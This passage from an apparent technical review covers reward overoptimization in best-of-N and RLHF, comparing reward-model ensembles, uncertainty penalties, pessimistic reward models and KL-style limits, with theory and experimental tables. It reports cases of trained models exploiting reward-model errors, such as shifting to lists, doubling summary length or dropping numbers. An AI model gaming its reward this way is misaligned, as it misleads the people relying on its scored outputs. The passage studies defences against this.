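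The experiments ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500 with reward models of 44 million parameters. The gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance rule (with λ = 0.5), with or without label noise. Under the mean, it declined only with noisy labels. At the largest N, the ensembles' gold scores exceeded the average for single members by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Because these percentages compare scores only at the largest N, they overstate the advantage over a single model with a well-chosen N.

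Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. The minimum and the variance rule also helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model that wrote the answers.

This experiment favours ensembles in one way, because the same gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the results. The members therefore could not learn a systematic bias from the labels that the true reward lacked. The flipped labels were random and did not consistently favour any style of answer. Human judges who like long answers would add a systematic bias that the members could learn.

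### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and asked how different ensemble members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble consists of five reward models built on the same pretrained model, and a pretraining ensemble of five each built on a different one.

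The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on the answers that a search selects. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Comparison with models that shared its pretraining therefore revealed only about half of the overestimate found by comparison with models that didn't.

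The table gives win rates for the largest reward models, with N = 64 for summaries and N = 32 for dialogue. The win rate is the share of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than an answer from the base model.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
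| Single reward model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Ensembles passed the equal-budget test here if the budget counts only candidates. But the mean did best in every column, so the gain came from averaging, and the more cautious rules reduced that gain. Caution helped slightly with the smallest reward models, where subtracting the standard deviation raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate on summaries from 72.1% to 73.1%. Coste and colleagues needed caution to prevent a decline with noisy labels, but the apparent conflict may come from the range of N. At N = 64, the selected summaries were still improving when scored by reward models from other pretraining runs, so there was no decline to prevent.

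The larger reward model used to evaluate these results was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, so it may share their errors. A PaLM 2 language model that was not trained on those comparisons also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models on both tasks. It rated ensembles with different pretraining seeds above ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds on summaries, but the difference on dialogue was not significant.

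### Ensembles in reinforcement learning

Training a language model against an ensemble is a harder test than best-of-N because it can move the model much further from the base model. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Coste and colleagues, the minimum and the variance rule reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the decline without notably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably lowered the score.

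Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. With the smallest reward models, they weakened the KL penalty on the summary task from 0.1 to 0.01. The score from their larger reward model fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean of a pretraining ensemble. Pretraining ensembles thus reduced the drop but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, the same change raised the score in all three cases.

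Training five full reward models takes a lot of memory. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains only a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices, so five ensemble members can share one frozen model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the trained corrections came to 1.25% of the model's parameters.

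Ordinary LoRA members were too similar for their disagreement to be useful. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked one matrix from each member and added a training term that rewards a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. This norm is small when the members are redundant. On a dialogue dataset, accuracy was 68.5% for a fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse ensemble.

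Training on the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to a clear decline on the summary task, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation eliminated the decline. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too severe for good answers that differ slightly from the training data. They did not test best-of-N, where the candidates stay fixed and the reward model only chooses among them.

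### Errors that every member shares

The main objection to ensembles is that disagreement measures only part of the error. Write member i's score for an answer as

rᵢ = r* + b + eᵢ,

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all members share, and eᵢ is a private error that averages zero and is independent of the other members' private errors. The mean score is r* + b + ē, where ē is the average private error. Member i therefore differs from the mean by eᵢ − ē. The shared error cancels, so the variance says nothing about b, however large it is.

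The same holds for the other rules. For any choice of λ and β, adding b to every member's score adds b to the mean, the minimum, the result of the variance rule and the exact cautious value.

A penalty can even increase a wrong answer's lead. Suppose a padded wrong answer has a true reward of 0 and a shared error of 1.5, and the members almost agree on its score, with a variance of 0.01. A short correct answer has a true reward of 1 and no shared error, but it is unusual, so the members disagree more, with a variance of 0.25. If the private errors average out, the mean scores are 1.5 and 1. With λ = 1, the variance rule gives 1.49 and 0.75, so the wrong answer's lead grows from 0.5 to 0.74.

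Adding members does not remove the error they share either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for ideal training on an ensemble's mean reward with a KL penalty. As the number of members K grows, the expected true reward approaches the value that training on the true reward plus the shared error, r* + b, would give. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. This limit is the best possible result for that penalty if b is zero, but otherwise a larger ensemble converges on the wrong target.

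Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in practice. Only about 8% of the answers in their dialogue comparisons were lists, and people did not prefer the lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Each trend also appeared in training against single ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data, where ensembles are known to underestimate uncertainty.

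### How much independent evidence a panel contains

The size of the shared part determines how much a larger ensemble can help. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' errors, which in the formula above is the variance of b divided by the total error variance. The average of K members is then as precise as the average of

K / (1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

members with fully independent errors. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many members the ensemble has.

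Two studies measured ρ for panels of judges, which are language models prompted to evaluate answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how one sentence relates to another, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people per item. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Established methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct labels.

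On three datasets, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel because the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, and a user without labelled examples would not have known which to pick.

Better judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from the benchmark RewardBench. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Although they came from different companies, they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

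The errors of frontier models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of three frontier models reached 93.3%. The small models' votes were more independent but also less accurate, so maximising independence alone is a poor way to choose members.

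### Selection with newer reward models

Correlated errors limit the benefit of a panel but do not rule it out. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) used a group of prompted language models as verifiers to choose among 16 answers. Each verifier approved or rejected one aspect of an answer, such as its arithmetic or logic, and the answer with the most approvals won. Across eight answer-writing models and four tasks, this method was more accurate than a single trained reward model in 21 of 32 cases, less accurate in 6 and equally accurate in 5. Lifshitz et al. chose the verifiers for each task using questions with known answers, which may explain part of the advantage.

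They used approvals because different reward models score on different scales, and averaging their scores can give very bad results. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to generate 100 answers to each question in four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge problems.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
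|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 68.4% |
| Mean of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weighted combination (Weaver) | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

On two of the four sets, averaging ten reward models did worse than taking the first answer. The early ensembles averaged copies of one design that were about equally accurate. Here the success rates of individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points, so weighting them equally gave the weak ones too much influence.

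Weaver, their own method, turns the scores of 33 reward models and judges into yes-or-no votes, discards the worst verifiers and weights the rest by estimated accuracy. It estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, using correct labels for only 1% of the questions. This assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Verifiers that share a bias violate this assumption, and their agreement could make them look more accurate than they are. The large gain shows that the method can still work well on questions with definite answers.

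A plain mean beat a single reward model in the early experiments but not in this mixed collection, where a weighted combination did much better than either. None of these newer experiments compared the mean with the minimum or a variance penalty, so they don't show whether pessimism adds anything to averaging with current reward models.

### The price of diversity

Developers can try to reduce the error that ensemble members share by making the members more different. Varying the fine-tuning seed takes the least compute but leaves the most shared error. Varying the pretraining seed helped more in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, but it requires pretraining several models. Using models from different companies avoids this pretraining, but their scores need a common scale, and the judge studies suggest that they may still share many errors.

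Training each member on different comparisons would remove mistakes peculiar to one group of annotators, but not a preference that most annotators share, such as a liking for confident prose. Detecting a shared preference requires examples whose true quality is known by other means. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find out which judges make the same mistakes and to choose the voting rule.

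Scoring with K full reward models also takes K times the computation. LoRA reduces the memory required, but if its corrections are spread throughout the network, each member still needs its own forward pass. A developer could instead use the same resources for one larger reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' win rates allow a rough comparison of the two options. The ensembles below average the scores of models with different pretraining seeds, and each ensemble has more parameters in total than the single model beside it.

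| Task | Five smaller models | Win rate | One larger model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 5 × 220 million | 72.1% | 770 million | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 5 × 770 million | 85.0% | 3 billion | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | 5 × 220 million | 75.2% | 770 million | 75.9% |
| Dialogue | 5 × 770 million | 79.2% | 3 billion | 77.9% |

The larger single model did better in three of the four cases, though only one difference was large. Coste and colleagues defend ensembles by arguing that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes far less compute than pretraining a bigger one. That argument is strongest when no bigger pretrained model is available, and it does not apply to ensembles whose members are pretrained separately.

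Distillation can remove most of the computation needed for scoring. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computation for scoring. But it outputs a single score, so a search that uses it has no information about where the original verifiers disagreed.

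## Uncertainty penalties computed from one reward model

A developer can avoid the extra compute of an ensemble by calculating a penalty from a single reward model. The penalty is based on how well the model's training data support a score or on how unusual an answer is.

### Uncertainty about the weights

Many settings of a reward model's weights would explain its training comparisons almost as well as the trained setting does. If nearly all of them give an answer the same score, the data support that score well. A Bayesian posterior distribution assigns each setting a probability based on a prior assumption and on how well the setting explains the data. A language model has far too many weights for this distribution to be computed exactly.

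The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its spread depends on the curvature of the training objective at that point. Where the curvature is high, a small change to a weight makes the comparisons much less probable, so the data determine that weight precisely. For a single weight, the standard deviation is one over the square root of the curvature. Suppose an answer's score changes by 2 for each unit of change in the weight. With a curvature of 400, the score has a standard deviation of 2/√400 = 0.1, and with a curvature of 4 it has one of 1. For many weights, the variance of the score is

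Λ(x, y) = gᵀ Σ g,

where g lists how much the score changes with each weight and Σ is the inverse of the matrix of curvatures.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied this to the LoRA weights of a reward model after ordinary training. They tried two penalised rewards, r − k · √Λ and r − k · Λ, where k sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model had 70 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled its training pairs and measured the results. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

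With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as N grew. Both penalties brought considerable gains, and the variance penalty may have been slightly better at smaller N. An ensemble of ordinary reward models also clearly beat the single one, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. The combined rule with the standard deviation penalty was

mean score − (k/K) · √(Λ₁ + … + Λ_K)

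for K members. It contains each member's own variance but not the disagreement between members. Two members that score an answer 5 and −5 therefore produce the same result as two that both score it 0, if their variances are the same.

Later work has varied how a single model represents its uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the last layer's weights as random variables. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses a reward model that outputs a confidence score alongside the usual score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared the accuracy and calibration of several common methods, including ensembles and Laplace approximations. Model size and starting point mattered most, and the results suggest that most earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already tuned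 for reward modelling than from a generic pretrained one. These tests used ordinary comparisons, so they do not establish how the methods behave on an answer selected from thousands.

### Uncertainty in the last layer

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, assume that the embedding is reliable and that the uncertainty lies in the last layer's weights. For an answer with embedding e, they compute

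U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = a · I + Σ eᵢ eᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over all answers in the training comparisons, I is the identity matrix, a is a small constant, and b depends on the required confidence level.

This generalizes the penalty for rarely tried actions. If n training answers share one embedding of length 1, a new answer with that embedding has U = b/√(a + n). An answer whose embedding is at right angles to theirs has U = b/√a. With a = 1 and n = 10,000, the values are about 0.01b and b. The measure adds little work to ordinary scoring because M⁻¹ has to be computed only once.

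Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, U plus a constant bounds the reward model's error with high probability. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against a reward model of the same size and used a 13-billion-parameter gold model to measure the true reward. U rose as the gap between the two scores widened. Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, together about as large as the single reward model, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts. Using five did not solve this problem.

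They also trained language models on human comparisons, subtracting a penalty based on U from each answer's reward. In human and GPT-4 judgments of the summaries, the model trained with this penalty beat the ordinarily trained model in 50% of cases and lost in 30%. It beat the model trained with the penalty from the three smaller models in 64% of cases and lost in 26%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test best-of-N, where the choice depends only on differences between candidates. Uncertainty common to every candidate should therefore not affect the choice, but it can weaken a penalty based on standard deviation. Suppose two answers have score variances of 0.04 and 1, so their standard deviations differ by 0.8. If an independent source of uncertainty adds 9 to both variances, the standard deviations become 3.007 and 3.162 and differ by only 0.16. Penalties based on variance would still differ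 by 0.96.

The Laplace version of the last-layer estimate in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) can produce such common uncertainty because it uses the difference between the two embeddings in each comparison. If both answers are always in English, the comparisons give no information about the weight on English, and every English candidate gets the same extra uncertainty. One remedy is to subtract the embedding of a reference answer from e before computing U. Zhang and colleagues' full training method uses reference answers similarly, and it beat the version without reference answers by 74% to 17% on summaries. Whether subtracting a reference embedding would help best-of-N is an open question.

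### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can also put the caution into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

(average score of best-of-n winners − average score of reference answers) + β · (loss on the training comparisons).

In each round, the base model writes n answers to a prompt, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest. The first term lowers that answer's score relative to a reference answer. The second term counteracts this if the lower score would contradict the human comparisons, so a high score can fall freely if the comparisons do not support it. Another answer may then score highest and have its score lowered in the same way.

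The resulting reward model needs no penalty or extra computation during search. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, its best-of-n choices are nearly as good as those of any other reward model whose choices the data cover. The proof assumes that the set of possible reward models includes the true reward. If human judges consistently prefer padded answers, the comparisons favor padding and the second term keeps its score high.

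The method was tested on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5 32B judge preferred the selected summary to a human-written one. Within each column, n is the same for fine-tuning and the final selection.

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

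The pessimistic model passed the equal-budget test at every n. The no-decline test is uninformative here because results with the ordinary reward model were still improving at n = 128. The experiment also did not test a search much larger than the one used in fine-tuning. Such a search could reach overrated answers that had never been selected in a round of fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning optimised harder against the reward model. Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model gave a win rate of 7.2%, and training against the pessimistic one gave 40.8%. Adding a KL penalty raised the ordinary model's result to 40.2%. The pessimistic reward model could therefore replace the KL penalty, but its win rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher.

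### Random network distillation and an older dispute

Random network distillation measures novelty without estimating a reward's uncertainty. It trains a neural network, the predictor, to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights on familiar data. The predictor's error should be low on inputs similar to that data and high on new ones. Online reinforcement learning adds this error to the reward as a bonus for exploring, and an offline method can subtract it instead.

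Researchers disagreed about whether this works offline. Rezaeifar and colleagues (2022) reported that the error did not separate logged actions from unfamiliar ones well enough. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment on the two-legged Walker2d and found that the error separated the actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 value functions. The only difference they found in the published code was that the earlier predictor had two fewer layers than its target. They could not confirm that this caused the earlier result, because the earlier paper did not list its settings.

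The penalty still produced poor policies at first, because the policy could not find low-penalty actions by gradient descent. Nikulin and colleagues solved this by changing how the random network combined states and actions, and the method then performed about as well as ensembles on D4RL. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it only evaluates the penalty on finished candidates, but it still needs prediction errors that rank candidates correctly. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* that a single random target gives inconsistent bonuses. They use several targets to approximate how often an input appears in the data.

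### Caution

Yu and colleagues adapt the idea to best-of-N under the name "caution". The target is no longer random. It is the internal state T(x, y) of the frozen reward model after its first ten layers, and a smaller network P learns to predict it. The score becomes

r_cautious(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where the last factor is the squared prediction error, summed over the features. This has the form of a lower confidence bound, although nothing guarantees that the penalty covers the reward model's error. Scoring requires a pass through the predictor as well as the reward model.

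The base model was Llama 3.2 3B, and the main reward model was OASST, a DeBERTa model. The predictor was trained on the base model's unlabeled answers to up to 5,000 prompts from the GSM8K training set. Rewards and prediction errors were each standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the experiments, λ was a mixing weight, with 0 using only the reward model and 1 using only the penalty. At λ = 0.8, one standard deviation of prediction error counts four times as much as one of reward.

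They tested the same predictor on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500 problems, and BigBench-Hard. The table gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
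| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score beat the peak of plain best-of-N, so tuning N alone could not have matched it. The combined score reduced the decline on all three benchmarks but did not eliminate it, and on BigBench-Hard it still lost 7.5 points.

### Penalty strength, random features and predictor size

Yu and colleagues varied λ on GSM8K and repeated each test with a random target network, as in ordinary random network distillation.

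| λ | Peak, reward model's features | Peak, random features | N = 512, reward model's features | N = 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Penalties of 0.6 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but a penalty of 0.2 recovered little of the loss. Random features slightly reduced the decline but also lowered the peak. The reward model's features therefore contain useful information that random ones lack. This could be information about errors in the reward, or just the general knowledge of language that any pretrained model has.

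Predictors with lower reconstruction loss were not better at detecting unusual answers. Those with the full architecture of the target had a loss of 0.127 and reached 78.4% and 80.2% at N = 512. Four simplified versions had about twice the loss and reached between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a powerful predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, which would reduce the contrast with familiar ones. Nikulin and colleagues likewise avoided predictors larger than the target because these sometimes predicted unfamiliar inputs too well.

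Features from deeper layers also helped. Final accuracy rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten, but that test used only 100 problems with 100 responses each.

### Unfamiliar answers and overrated answers

On GSM8K at N = 512, selecting answers by the penalty alone instead of the reward model's score raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Using both added only another 0.8 points, and on the other two benchmarks it gave worse results than the penalty alone. This is odd for a lower confidence bound, which uses the penalty to correct an estimate of quality. The penalty alone selects the answer whose features are easiest to predict. If that answer is often correct, familiar answers must tend to be correct on these tasks.

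Formatting is a likely reason. The GSM8K prompt told the model to end with its numerical answer after four hash signs. Yu and colleagues explain that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer, but some don't follow the required format, and the penalty at least filters those out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong and badly formatted solution first out of 1,000, and the combined score moved it to 996th. On a different problem, the combined score moved a short, correct and well-formatted solution from 976th to first. Because correctness and formatting changed together, these examples don't show which of them explains the new rankings.

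The 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard also suggests a formatting problem, because many of the tasks offer only a few possible answers and guessing would score much higher. The reward model was probably selecting responses in which the grader could not find a valid answer. Some may have been incomplete, since generation stopped at 1,024 tokens (500 on GSM8K) and a preference for long answers would favour responses that reached the limit. Avoiding such responses is useful, but a program that checks for a final answer could do it without a neural network.

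The paper's theory does not resolve this. It describes answers by their features and assumes that the true reward depends only on a familiar subset of those features. The reward model is exact on that subset and can be wrong elsewhere. If the predictor trains only on answers within the subset, its error measures how far a new answer lies outside it. Yu and colleagues prove that the ratio of the cautious choice's reward to the best candidate's then approaches 1 as N grows. Plain best-of-N gets a fixed fraction of the best candidate's reward, for example 71% if the familiar and unfamiliar features contribute equally to the variation in scores.

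But even plain best-of-N keeps improving with N in this theoretical model, so the theorem does not describe the decline in the experiments. The theory also assumes that the predictor trains on a narrower set of answers than the base model produces, whereas in the experiments it trained on the base model's own samples. In the linear version of the theory, training on those samples would make the prediction error zero everywhere. The assumptions also rule out answers that are better because of what makes them unusual.

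### Controls that would separate the explanations

Yu and colleagues compared caution with other ways of softening best-of-N, but not with majority vote or a format check. Most of the missing tests could use the same candidates.

| Test | If the penalty detects overrated answers | If it selects familiar, well-formatted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Discard badly formatted answers first, then compare the rules | Caution still helps | Most of its advantage disappears |
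| Return the most common final answer | Caution does better | Majority vote does about as well |
| Use a stronger reward model that still declines at large N | Caution still improves on it | Caution helps less or does harm |
| Predict features of a language model never trained on comparisons | The benefit shrinks | The benefit stays about the same |

Majority vote is an important baseline because it also favours what the base model usually produces. It beat the average of ten reward models in the experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. Testing with a stronger reward model matters because OASST dates from 2023. Yu and colleagues show that performance on GSM8K also declines with two small Skywork reward models, but they report results for caution only with OASST.

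A more direct test would check whether, among well-formatted answers with nearly the same reward score, those with larger prediction errors are wrong more often. A penalty that tracks overrating should pass this test at the top of the score range, where best-of-N selects its answer. It would still miss answers that are both familiar and overrated. If the base model often pads its answers and the reward model gives padded answers higher scores, the predictor will have been trained on many padded answers and the penalty will be small.

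The opposite mistake is to reject a better but unusual answer. Suppose a base model solves 80% of problems on nearly every attempt and the rest only one time in twenty. A rule that always returns a typical answer would score about 80% but fail almost all the hard problems. Yet 512 samples would contain about 26 correct solutions to each hard problem. Average accuracy would hide this failure, so experimenters should report results separately for problems the base model usually solves and those it rarely solves.

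## Keeping the choice close to the base model

One form of pessimism limits how far a search can raise an answer's probability above its probability under the base model, so a rare answer stays fairly rare however high it scores. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, this limit doesn't require an estimate of which scores are unreliable. It also leaves the score unchanged, whereas the caution rule of Yu and colleagues lowers it.

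Suppose a base model gives one of four answers to a prompt, and the reward model badly overrates the fourth.

| Answer | Base model's probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1% | 1.0 | 0 |

Best-of-N returns answer 4, the error, whenever it appears among the candidates. The chance of this is 7% at N = 7, 63% at N = 100 and over 99% at N = 500, and it approaches 100% as N grows.

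### Coverage and reward error

Huang and colleagues analyse what a search can achieve on a single prompt using two quantities. The coverage coefficient compares a good policy π* with the base model π:

C* = average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x) over answers y drawn from π*.

A low coefficient means the base model already gives the good policy's answers often. The coefficient is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, for a policy that always returns answer 3, and 100 for one that always returns answer 4. If a base model solves a problem one time in twenty, the coefficient is 20 for the policy that returns only the base model's correct solutions.

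The other quantity is the reward model's mean-squared error on the base model's own answers:

ε² = average of (score − true reward)² over answers y drawn from π.

Only answer 4 has an error in the example, so ε² = 0.01 · 1² = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

When a policy with coverage coefficient C returns an answer, the score is wrong by at most √(C · ε²) on average. This limit is 0.23 for the policy that always returns answer 3 and 1 for the policy that always returns answer 4, which the reward model overrates by exactly 1. A low average error is therefore reassuring only for policies that stay close to the base model.

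### What best-of-N can achieve

Huang and colleagues measure regret against π* and prove that no algorithm can do well on every problem. For any coverage level C* of at least 16 that the base model allows, and any algorithm, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε such that

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C* · ε²).

With C* = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation cannot reduce it, because different true rewards are consistent with the same scores. The figure is a worst case, and a particular reward model's errors may do less harm.

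For best-of-N, they prove that once N is large enough for the candidates to include good answers,

regret ≲ R · C* · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²),

where R is the highest possible reward and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term is the risk that the candidates include nothing as good as π* would return, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the cost of exploiting errors, and it grows without limit. It follows from the inequality above. The density of the winner's quantile, N · u^(N−1), never exceeds N, so best-of-N has a coverage coefficient of at most N.

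On some constructed problems the regret does rise in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof. A user therefore has to choose N to balance the two terms, and the best balance gives a regret of about (C* · ε²)^(1/3) when R = 1. With C* = 20 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best N is about 160 and the regret is about 0.13. The lower bound for all algorithms is on the scale of √(C* · ε²), which is 0.045. For every N there is a problem on which best-of-N has regret above that scale, so tuning N cannot always close the gap.

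Best-of-N does better under a stricter kind of coverage, which uses the largest ratio π*(y | x) / π(y | x) instead of the average. If that ratio is moderate, a well-chosen N nearly matches the lower bound. The largest ratio can be much higher than the average. Suppose π* mostly behaves like the base model, but one time in a thousand gives an answer that the base model gives one time in a million. The largest ratio is then 1,000, while the average is about 2.

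On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, however, the two coincide. If the base model is right with probability p, the policy that returns only its correct answers has a ratio of 1/p for each one. In theory, then, best-of-N with the right N should be hard to beat on maths problems with a single final answer. Sriraman and Block also prove that a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal on win rate.

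### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

Best-of-N has one setting, N, which controls both how many good answers the search finds and how hard it exploits the scores. Huang and colleagues separate these in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. N is the computing budget, and a second setting, β, is the strength of the caution. The algorithm aims for the policy that maximises

average score − β · D, where D = ½ · average over π of (new probability / base probability − 1)².

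D is the chi-squared divergence, which also appeared, apart from the factor ½, in conservative Q-learning. It equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the new policy's coverage coefficient. The penalty thus grows with the same quantity that limits the error of the scores. The policy that maximises the objective has a simple form:

new probability = base probability · max(0, (score − λ) / β),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer that scores below λ is never returned. Above λ, the weight rises in a straight line with the score.

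The program approximates this policy in three steps:

1. It draws N answers from the base model and scores them.
2. It finds the λ for which the weights max(0, (score − λ) / β) average 1 over the N candidates. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. It goes through the candidates in the order they were drawn and accepts each with probability weight/M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest possible weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

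In the example with β = 0.05, and with enough samples to estimate λ accurately, λ is 0.546. The four weights are 0, 1.08, 3.08 and 9.08, and M is also 9.08, so the program accepts the answers with probabilities of 0%, 12%, 34% and 100%. Only one candidate in a hundred is answer 4, and the program accepts something after about nine candidates on average, so it usually stops before it reaches the error. It returns answer 4 only 9% of the time. Raising N further doesn't change this figure, whereas best-of-N would search every additional candidate for a higher score.

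The program never calculates an answer's probability. Rare answers seldom appear among the samples, and the weights depend only on the scores. Like any rule that uses only scores, the method cannot beat best-of-N at the same N if a higher score never implies a lower expected true reward. It also offers little protection against an error that the base model makes often. If answers 3 and 4 swapped probabilities, so that the base model gave the overrated answer 19% of the time, the rule would return it every time at β = 0.05 and 61% of the time at β = 0.2.

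### The guarantee

If N is at least on the order of R/β, apart from a logarithmic factor, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism satisfies

regret ≲ √(C* · ε²) + β · C* + ε²/β.

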